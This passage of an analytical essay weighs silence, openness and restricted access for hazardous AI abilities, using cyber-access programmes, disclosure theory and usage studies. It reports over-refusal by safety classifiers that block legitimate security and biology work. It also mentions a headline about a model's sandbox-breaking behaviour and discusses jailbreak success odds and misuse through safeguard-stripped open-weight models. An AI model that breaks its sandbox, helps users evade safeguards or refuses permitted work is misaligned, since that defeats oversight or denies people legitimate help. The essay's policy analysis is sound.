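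Some people in biosecurity are also trying to borrow coordinated disclosure. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium founded in 2024 that coordinates the response to weaknesses in software for screening synthetic DNA. These weaknesses often come from new biological knowledge or problems in public databases, so they tend to affect several tools at once, and a repair by one company may leave the others exposed. The consortium gives biology something like software vendors, who can fix flaws in the screening of DNA orders, but it can't supply a treatment for a disease made with DNA that gets past screening.

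Notice of a hazardous capability gives defenders useful time only if they act on it faster than misusers do, and a public announcement reaches both groups at once. That favours telling defenders first, as security researchers do when they find software flaws. A developer can warn a bank's fraud department early, but it can't do the same for the customers fraudsters will call, because it doesn't know who they are.

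## The case for opening hazardous abilities to selected users only

Supporters of restricted access want to give defenders a hazardous ability while keeping it from the public. This goes further than warning a bank's fraud department before anyone else, which already treats two groups differently. Supporters think a developer can show an ability to some users and hide it from others, because users don't all have to get the same product. An AI company can see which account sends each request, so it can give a volunteer who maintains free software more access than a former employee with a grudge, provided it can tell them apart.

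### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing any version to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in critical software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it would test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models like Mythos Preview more widely.

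The announcement openly described what the model could do but withheld the details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic wrote that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave technical details only for some of the flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document, which lets Anthropic prove later that it had the document without revealing the contents now.

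Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic didn't need a public announcement to reach them. Anthropic said the matter was urgent because such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It wanted other software makers, researchers and governments to start preparing.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June, Anthropic released the same class of model to the public with some of its abilities blocked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, share one underlying model. Fable has classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The service passes flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8,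 and informs the user.

Anthropic has kept the pairing since. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic (2026) describes the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as "two configurations" of a single model. In November it replaced them with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications now send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

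The pairing weakens the barrier. In April the former employee had no way to send Mythos Preview a prompt. Now he can ask Fable, which runs the same model as Mythos, to break into his old firm's website, and he only has to get past the safeguards. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 had not produced a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for nearly any kind of request. That is reassuring, but he needs only a method that works for his one task.

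In exchange, the public gets a stronger model for everything else. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards reduce performance very little there. They limit users more in the fields they cover. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

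Classifiers also stop harmless requests. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the new safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, the old ones blocked many requests from people who posed no danger.

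### What applicants have to prove

People whose legitimate security work triggers these blocks can apply for looser ones. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of special access with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms, which are given below as of early December. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

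| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Main checks | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Identity or business verification, description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | The same, plus evidence such as professional certifications or credit for past discoveries | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
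| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For the two higher tiers it must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning applicants down, including the risk that someone might divert the ability to other uses or force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

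Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.

Anthropic also retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, and by default people review its automated safety flags. Customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for now, which leaves gaps in the data.

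People without approval can still use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. The October version of the rules also listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. The volunteer needs that, but the restriction to one's own code is hard to enforce. Anyone can download the source code of free software, so an intruder can present her program as his own.

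Access has widened quickly. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the start, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By December, an independent bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. Anthropic has moved the original Glasswing members into the Specialized tier.

### Astra's limited cyber features

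OpenAI also released a general model while withholding some of its abilities. The company said in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working exploits for them without human help. In one assessment, Astra combined flaws in a hardened browser so that opening a web page let it run commands on the computer.

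OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit its advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Approved defenders would get access next, through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers, Daybreak Blue, which offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers models trained specifically for security research.

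In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and that the other approved Red customers would follow over the coming weeks. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

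The public version of Astra relies on refusals, backed by classifiers and monitoring. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

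### Announcing an ability while blocking it

Anthropic and OpenAI announced these abilities publicly but blocked most people from using them. Because their programmes rely on restricting access, even if they succeed, that won't show that keeping abilities obscure works.

Their announcements do create the attention hazard that supporters of silence worry about. The former employee may read about Astra, find that it refuses him, and try another company's model. A developer could avoid this by restricting an ability and keeping quiet about it, as Anthropic did while the first partners were trying out Mythos Preview. But a quiet programme reaches only the defenders the company thinks to contact, because others can't apply for access they don't know about.

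### Safety claims that also sell

Calling a model too dangerous for general release is also good advertising. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, called the release of Fable 5 partly "competitive, plain and simple". Fortune reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Companies have reason to copy a successful pitch. According to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AppSec Santa (2026), a security practitioner's newsletter, OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model soon after "dissing" Anthropic for limiting Mythos.

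However, a claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it. Software maintainers could check the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber had less support when the model came out. OpenAI said the model had helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the core, or kernel, of the Linux operating system, including 588 that nobody had known about. International Business Times Australia noted that independent verification was still limited.

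Commercial motives are more worrying when a company decides to loosen a restriction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made wider access depend on building sufficient safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing Glasswing. The safeguards may well have been ready, but Anthropic made that judgment itself and stood to earn money from the release. Outside testing helps with this conflict of interest. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

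### Defenders who are left out

Boehm also objected to how few defenders had access before Fable came out. When only 200 organisations have an ability, he said, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a concern about power, since AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The public safeguards also hinder defenders outside the programmes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

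The companies have answered parts of this complaint. Anthropic lets individuals apply for Defense Access, and AppSec Santa reports that its author was blocked one morning and approved that afternoon, though this is only one researcher's experience. Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced grants for patching widely used open-source projects. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

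An independent researcher who writes exploits can't get Red Team Access, because only organisations can apply. To qualify, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Access can also depend on location. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations. Anthropic also had to suspend Mythos 5 for a time, and restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

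Restricted access also doesn't help people who never think to apply. To apply, the volunteer would have to know that a model can find security holes, run into a block, and then believe that her small project justifies showing a company her passport. The public version could suggest a basic security review or leave offensive work out of its suggestions, but the verification programme does neither.

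### What vetting can miss

An identity check establishes who someone is but is weak evidence of what they intend. An employee of a respectable firm may have a grudge, and a thief may take over an approved account. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest that they have the required security controls.

Opening a programme to more people makes such failures more likely even if the checks stay equally good. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in a thousand has harmful aims and the checks catch 90% of them. A programme with 200 applicants would have about a 2% chance of admitting someone with harmful aims, while one with 20,000 applicants would admit two such people on average.

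Supporters reply that other protections back up the vetting. Anthropic makes approved organisations replace certain access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen one works. It keeps records by default and can withdraw access at any time. Someone who has shown an ID is also more likely to be caught misusing a model than someone with an anonymous account. These measures should deter an opportunist, but a state that supplies its agents with convincing credentials may get past them. Access tiers limit the damage, since a person who fools the checks for Defense Access still lacks the permissions of a red team.

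People who fail vetting, or never try it, can also attack the public safeguards. OpenAI's refusal rate was 91.5%, so 8.5% of its test requests got past that layer. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone making ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk may be lower, because classifiers also check requests and OpenAI can tighten limits on suspicious accounts. But someone who learns from failed attempts could do better than this calculation assumes.

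### How long a restriction lasts

A company can restrict only its own models. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer then can't check users' identities or cut them off, and users can train the model to stop refusing. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, restricting Mythos Preview will do little to keep that level of ability from people who would misuse it.

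Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class "within 6 to 12 months" and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Counting from June 2026, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing, that means between December 2026 and June 2027. The prediction covers competitors in general, and an open-weight model could arrive later than a closed one. Anthropic also has an interest in making defenders feel rushed. Still, its forecast implies that the restriction will keep the ability scarce only temporarily.

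Supporters answer that a few months are worth having if defenders use them. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by early June. Each flaw they repair before attackers get a comparable model is one fewer to exploit.

However, finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until a maintainer writes a patch and users install it. Announcing a patch can help attackers by pointing them to the flaw. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel. An organisation that takes a month to install updates could still be exposed when open-weight models catch up. A short delay helps even less in biology, where fixes can take years.

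Restrictions also hurt defenders more as the gap closes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Whether they are right depends on how good those models are at the task. Where an open-weight model is just as good as the restricted one, the restriction mainly slows down the people who obey it.

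## Which quantities decide the dispute

People who favour silence, openness or restricted access can agree on the facts of a case and still recommend different policies. They often disagree about quantities, such as how many misusers would find the ability by themselves and how much defenders would gain from hearing about it. Two older accounts of disclosure, one by a lawyer and one by two AI governance researchers, set out the quantities that matter. Simple arithmetic then shows which quantities can change the recommendation.

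### Swire's account of when disclosure helps security

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Peter Swire (2004), a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, told a mailing list of security specialists that two contradictory slogans are both often wrong. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warns that "loose lips sink ships".

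Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises an article in which Swire sorts disclosures into four cases. The cases depend on how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
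| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

People who want to keep hazardous AI abilities secret think they are in the military case, while their opponents think they are in the open source case. Supporters of restricted access think disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot, so they want to choose who receives the information. In the public domain case, disclosure makes little difference to security.

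Swire worked out how to tell the cases apart in an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. How long the pit protects the house depends on how well it stops a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether the owner can move the pit.

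In his software example, a program has twelve ways in, and the designer has fitted eleven of them with traps that permanently freeze the program. An intruder with one copy and one try has a 1 in 12 chance of getting in. With plenty of copies, he can rule out each trap as it springs, so he needs 6.5 tries on average and at most twelve. Twelve intruders who share their results need at most one try each. If the designer could shuffle the traps after every attempt, nobody would learn anything useful from a failed try, and each try would again have a 1 in 12 chance.

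Leaving an AI ability unadvertised protects it poorly, by most of Swire's factors, once someone starts looking for it. A prompt takes seconds to write, the answer usually shows whether it worked, and anyone who succeeds can post the wording online. The developer can't move the ability elsewhere. But Swire's factors, like Shannon's maxim, don't cover people who aren't looking for the ability.

Dave Aitel, a security specialist on the mailing list, thought Swire was still too generous to secrecy. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs to. Swire answered that the program may be on someone else's system, where the attacker doesn't have continuous access. Most commercial AI assistants run on the company's own machines, so the company can limit a user's attempts or close the account, but it can't do this with an open-weight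 model.

Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a burglar who falls into a pit learns where it is but can walk past a hidden camera repeatedly without noticing it. By this reasoning, a developer could announce an ability and still keep secret how the developer detects misuse.

Swire also interviewed network security experts, who suggested that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and get stuck when a step fails. He concluded that obscurity has a "practical, albeit limited" benefit against them. That benefit is presumably smaller now that attackers can ask an AI model why a step failed.

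Swire wanted systematic research on how fast such knowledge spreads. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* later compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. That supports Swire's view that disclosure can help attackers, but the comparison doesn't cover how much it helped defenders.

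Swire's account is hard to apply because it has no numbers. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a security blog post, pointed out that Swire rates his factors only as high or low. It also argued that defenders will struggle to estimate how much attackers learn, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire replied that the amount was often hard to estimate.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who gains from publication

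In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, and two master's students built and published their own version to show that withholding was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments hold for AI research.

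Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask what they would want everyone in the field to do. An AI company that advertises a hazardous ability because its competitors will do so anyway is making the argument Shevlane and Dafoe reject.

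Attackers also have to notice a publication, understand it and be able to use it. One that contains everything they need is more dangerous than one that requires a lot of extra money and expertise. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since someone who knows how a detector works may be able to avoid it.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in the middle, who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what someone publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who nearly had it themselves, while ready-made code helps people with much less skill. An example prompt in an AI assistant is closer to ready-made code because the user only has to click on it, so it extends the zone to the least capable misusers.

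For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe again ask who would have known without the disclosure. A warning is redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, but knowing about a particular weakness is valuable if there are many hidden ones. They also ask how many more people will work on a solution after the disclosure, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it will spread.

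These last two factors vary a great deal. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build defenses against a nuclear attack.

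Disclosure can also push defenders to make security improvements they have been putting off. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes public reports by an American government watchdog on weak defences at commercial nuclear power plants. The reports made the weaknesses known to terrorists, but they also played a key part in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter security standards.

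Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which are harder to patch than code.

They support this with examples and don't try to measure how often it is true. They were writing about research papers, before chat assistants became popular. They deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, and say these could outweigh the harm. That omission matters a lot for an AI assistant, because developers make its abilities known mainly so that people can use them for ordinary work.

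### A calculation with invented numbers

Both accounts can be reduced to a short formula. The version below is only an illustration. It does not come from Swire or from Shevlane and Dafoe, and all its numbers are invented. For each group of potential misusers,

expected harm = *N* × *a* × *s* × *h*

where *N* is the number of people in the group, *a* is the share who think of the ability, *s* is the share of those people who manage to obtain and use it, and *h* is the harm each success does. Adding up the groups gives the total. The argument from lost attempts was mostly about *a*, but the harm also depends on *s* and *h*.

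Suppose there are 10,000 opportunists and 50 skilled adversaries. Showing the ability openly raises the share who think of it from 2% to 20% among opportunists and from 90% to 100% among skilled adversaries.

| Group | People | Share who succeed once they think of it | Successes if obscure | Successes if visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 200 |
| Skilled adversaries | 50 | 80% | 36 | 40 |
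| Total | 10,050 | | 56 | 240 |

Successful misuse more than quadruples, but the number of successes alone doesn't determine the strength of the case for silence. Total harm also depends on how much damage a skilled adversary does per success compared with an opportunist.

| Harm per skilled success | Total if obscure | Total if visible | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 240 | 329% |
| 10 | 380 | 600 | 58% |
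| 100 | 3,620 | 4,200 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 36,020 | 40,200 | 12% |

If a skilled adversary does 1,000 times as much harm, visibility raises total harm by only about 12%, a figure opponents of obscurity could cite. But the total is much larger in this case, so the extra harm is 4,180 units, compared with 184 units when every success does equal harm.

Nearly all of those 4,180 units come from four extra successes by skilled adversaries. Five of the 50 hadn't thought of the ability while it was obscure, and four of those five succeed once they hear of it. If all 50 had already known, visibility would have raised total harm by less than half of one per cent. The claim that skilled adversaries find everything anyway therefore settles the dispute only if it is true of virtually all of them, not just most.

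Restricted access lowers *s*, the share who succeed. Suppose the developer announces the ability but puts it behind identity checks and refusals, which cut success from 10% to 1% among opportunists and from 80% to 40% among skilled adversaries. People know as much about the ability as before, but total harm falls to 20,020 units, compared with 36,020 under silence. Harm would reach the level under silence only if 72% of skilled adversaries got through the barrier. The advantage over silence disappears once adversaries can switch to an equally good open-weight model. Keeping the restricted ability quiet as well would lower harm only slightly further, to 18,002 units.

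### Adding the people who would benefit

The same formula applies to legitimate users if the last term is the benefit of each successful use. Suppose a million people could benefit, and showing them the ability raises the share who think of it from 5% to 40%. If half of those who think of it succeed, beneficial uses rise from 25,000 to 200,000.

To compare the 175,000 extra uses with the extra harm, suppose each opportunist's success costs the victims $1,000 and each skilled adversary's costs $1 million. Without a barrier, visibility then adds $4.18 million of harm, so it is justified if the average extra use is worth more than about $24. A tool that saves someone an evening's work could easily be worth more than that.

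If each skilled success cost $1 billion, the average extra use would have to be worth about $23,000. Few everyday uses are worth that much. So someone can consistently want assistants to advertise their debugging skill but not abilities that would help with a pathogen. But if all 50 skilled adversaries already knew about the ability, the required value would drop to about $1 in either case, because advertising it would add only the opportunists' misuse.

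Some legitimate uses also reduce the harm directly. When the volunteer who maintains free software finds and fixes a security hole, she makes misusers less likely to succeed. If enough such fixes lowered the skilled adversaries' success rate from 80% to 72%, they would cancel out the four extra successes.

Obscurity also changes the mix of people who find an ability. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose between examining an open system, which takes no effort, and a closed one, which does. In the model, good and bad hackers are equally skilled, but the bad ones tend to gain more from finding a flaw, so they are more willing to make the effort. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad one is more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

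In the invented numbers above, misusers' share of successful users similarly falls from about 0.22% while the ability is obscure to about 0.12% once it is visible. But the proof doesn't apply to AI abilities, because Park and Park assume that a good hacker who finds a flaw first will have it fixed. When the volunteer discovers that a model can find security holes, other people can still use that ability, so the number of misusers matters more than their share.

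A company also has competitive reasons to show or hide an ability. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire argues that a firm's competitive motive is largely independent of its security motive. An AI company can earn money from many of the 175,000 extra uses, while other people bear most of the harm. It may therefore advertise an ability even when the total harm outweighs the total benefit.

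Different invented numbers would favour a different policy, so the dispute turns on the real values of a few quantities:

- **What legitimate users miss.** If most people who would benefit from an ability find it anyway, showing it to them adds little.
- **Whether novices are held back.** Opportunists may have as much trouble with a chat box as other beginners do, or they may try harder because they want something specific.
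- **What visibility does to misuse.** The jump from 2% to 20% among opportunists drives the number of successes, and it could be far too high or too low.
- **Whether suggestions can be selective.** An assistant that offered an ability only where it was likely to help could raise awareness among legitimate users without raising it as much among misusers.
- **How fast obscurity decays.** Silence prevents harm only until misusers find the ability by themselves, hear about it from someone else or use software that searches for it.

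## How much of a model's ability legitimate users miss

The invented figures above assumed that only 5% of the people who could benefit from an ability would think of it by themselves. The true share matters, but people who do ask a model for help can also get little out of it. Usage records from AI companies give some idea of how many people never ask, and experiments that give people a model and a task show how well they do once they ask.

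### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. To estimate this gap, OpenAI compared how many reasoning tokens the model produced for different subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan. Reasoning tokens are the word fragments a model produces while working through a problem before it answers, and harder questions usually take more of them.

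A subscriber at the 95th percentile, whom OpenAI calls a power user, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Power users used almost three times as many per message, so they presumably also send more messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber, and more than five times as many per message.

OpenAI compared only ChatGPT Plus subscribers so that everyone had the same tools. This excludes free users and the heaviest users, who pay for ChatGPT Pro or connect their own software to the models. OpenAI thinks the true gap is larger than the one it measured.

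Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model did, not how much the user gained or could have gained. Someone who mostly asks for recipes needs few of them and may be missing nothing, while a mathematician would need many even if every subscriber knew exactly what ChatGPT could do.

OpenAI's figures on particular features are easier to interpret. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for large organisations) at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, which draws charts and conclusions from an uploaded spreadsheet. 14% had never used reasoning, and 12% had never used search. Their employers were already paying for all three. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of these people knew about the features, or how many had work that called for them.

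OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. The features may have saved them the time, or people whose work suits ChatGPT may use more of its features.

OpenAI has an interest in the finding. The same document promotes OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments training, certificates and tools for schools and health systems as ways to close the overhang. The numbers may still be right, but OpenAI chose the measure and other people can't easily check it.

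### Perhaps people have little use for it

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans draws a less flattering conclusion from similar data. He calls talk of a capability gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that OpenAI hasn't yet made something most people want to use often. He points out that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only about 5% of users pay. He argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed people's lives if they can't think of anything to do with it on an average day.

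Evans doubts that a better model would help such people. He thinks it at least as likely that they are stuck on what he calls the "blank screen problem", which is poor discoverability, or that a chatbot is the wrong product for what they need.

Low usage fits both accounts equally well. To tell them apart, someone would have to show people an ability they had never tried and see whether they kept using it. Neither OpenAI nor Evans reports such a test.

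Some people miss abilities they would want. Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, describes several cases in the blog post *People do not understand how LLMs can/cannot help them*. A student couldn't find information about an obscure software library and hadn't realised that GPT might help. A researcher in digital humanities was analysing texts in Aramaic and didn't know that larger models could read it. Both had a specific task and needed only to be told that a model might help. Reiter also met people who expected too much, such as an acquaintance who had read about AI diagnosis and concluded that it could replace doctors. These examples are too few to show how common either mistake is.

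### What happens when people do ask

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a study in which participants did not have to think of asking a model for help. They recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024 and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as though the participant were the patient. The scenarios included a sudden severe headache, gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to that choice.

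The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants identified conditions correctly if they named at least one on the doctors' list.

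| | Relevant condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with participants using a model | Significantly better | No significant difference |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming medical conditions than the control group, who had no chatbot and had 1.76 times the odds of getting one right. The usual summary is only that people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

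The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% in naming the illness also makes the models look more useful than they were. What a patient does next matters more than the name of the illness, and the models got the next step right only a little over half the time, even when given every fact. Participants scored about 12 percentage points lower than the models on the next step, compared with about 60 points lower on naming the illness.

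### Where the answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also checked which conditions the models mentioned in the conversations. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. So about 26 of the 60 points lost came from conversations in which the model never mentioned a relevant condition. At least 34 more came from conversations in which the model mentioned one but the participant left it out of their answer.

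The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour. The participant left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones.

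All these participants had the facts in writing, but they didn't know which details the model needed, something doctors spend years learning. Some also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One held facts back to test the model's suggestions against them later.

The models caused part of the early loss. In two of the 30 conversations, a model focused on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia", and in two others it started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as more details came in. The participants' wording also affected the advice they got. Newsmax (2026), in *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice*, carries a Reuters account of two participants who both described a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital,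 but the model advised the other, who called the headache "terrible", to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came later, when participants judged the answers. This is the intentionality gap that Subramonyam and colleagues describe. A model suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of them were right. Of the conditions that participants finally wrote down, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One of the study's doctors adds, in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that participants did not always notice the right diagnosis or remember it when they answered. Two participants seem to have trusted the model partly because it sounded like a confident person.

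The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. This suggests that a user who reads carefully and describes symptoms clearly can get much more from the same models. However, GPT-4o may have recognised some of the conditions without help, so the comparison is imperfect.

Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the New York Times that people may ask about made-up illnesses differently than they would about their own. Someone in real pain might try harder to describe it, or might be too ill or frightened to describe it well.

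### Whether newer models have closed the gap

All three models were old by the time the study came out in February 2026, and OpenAI had withdrawn the one it supplied. A spokesperson told the New York Times that, by the company's own figures, its current models were much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. A lack of medical knowledge, at least, is no longer the obstacle. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) gives scores of 92% to 99% for four recent models on MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing questions. But high exam scores don't guarantee that users will do well with a model. Bean and colleagues found that MedQA scores above 80% sometimes went with success rates below 20% among people using the same model.

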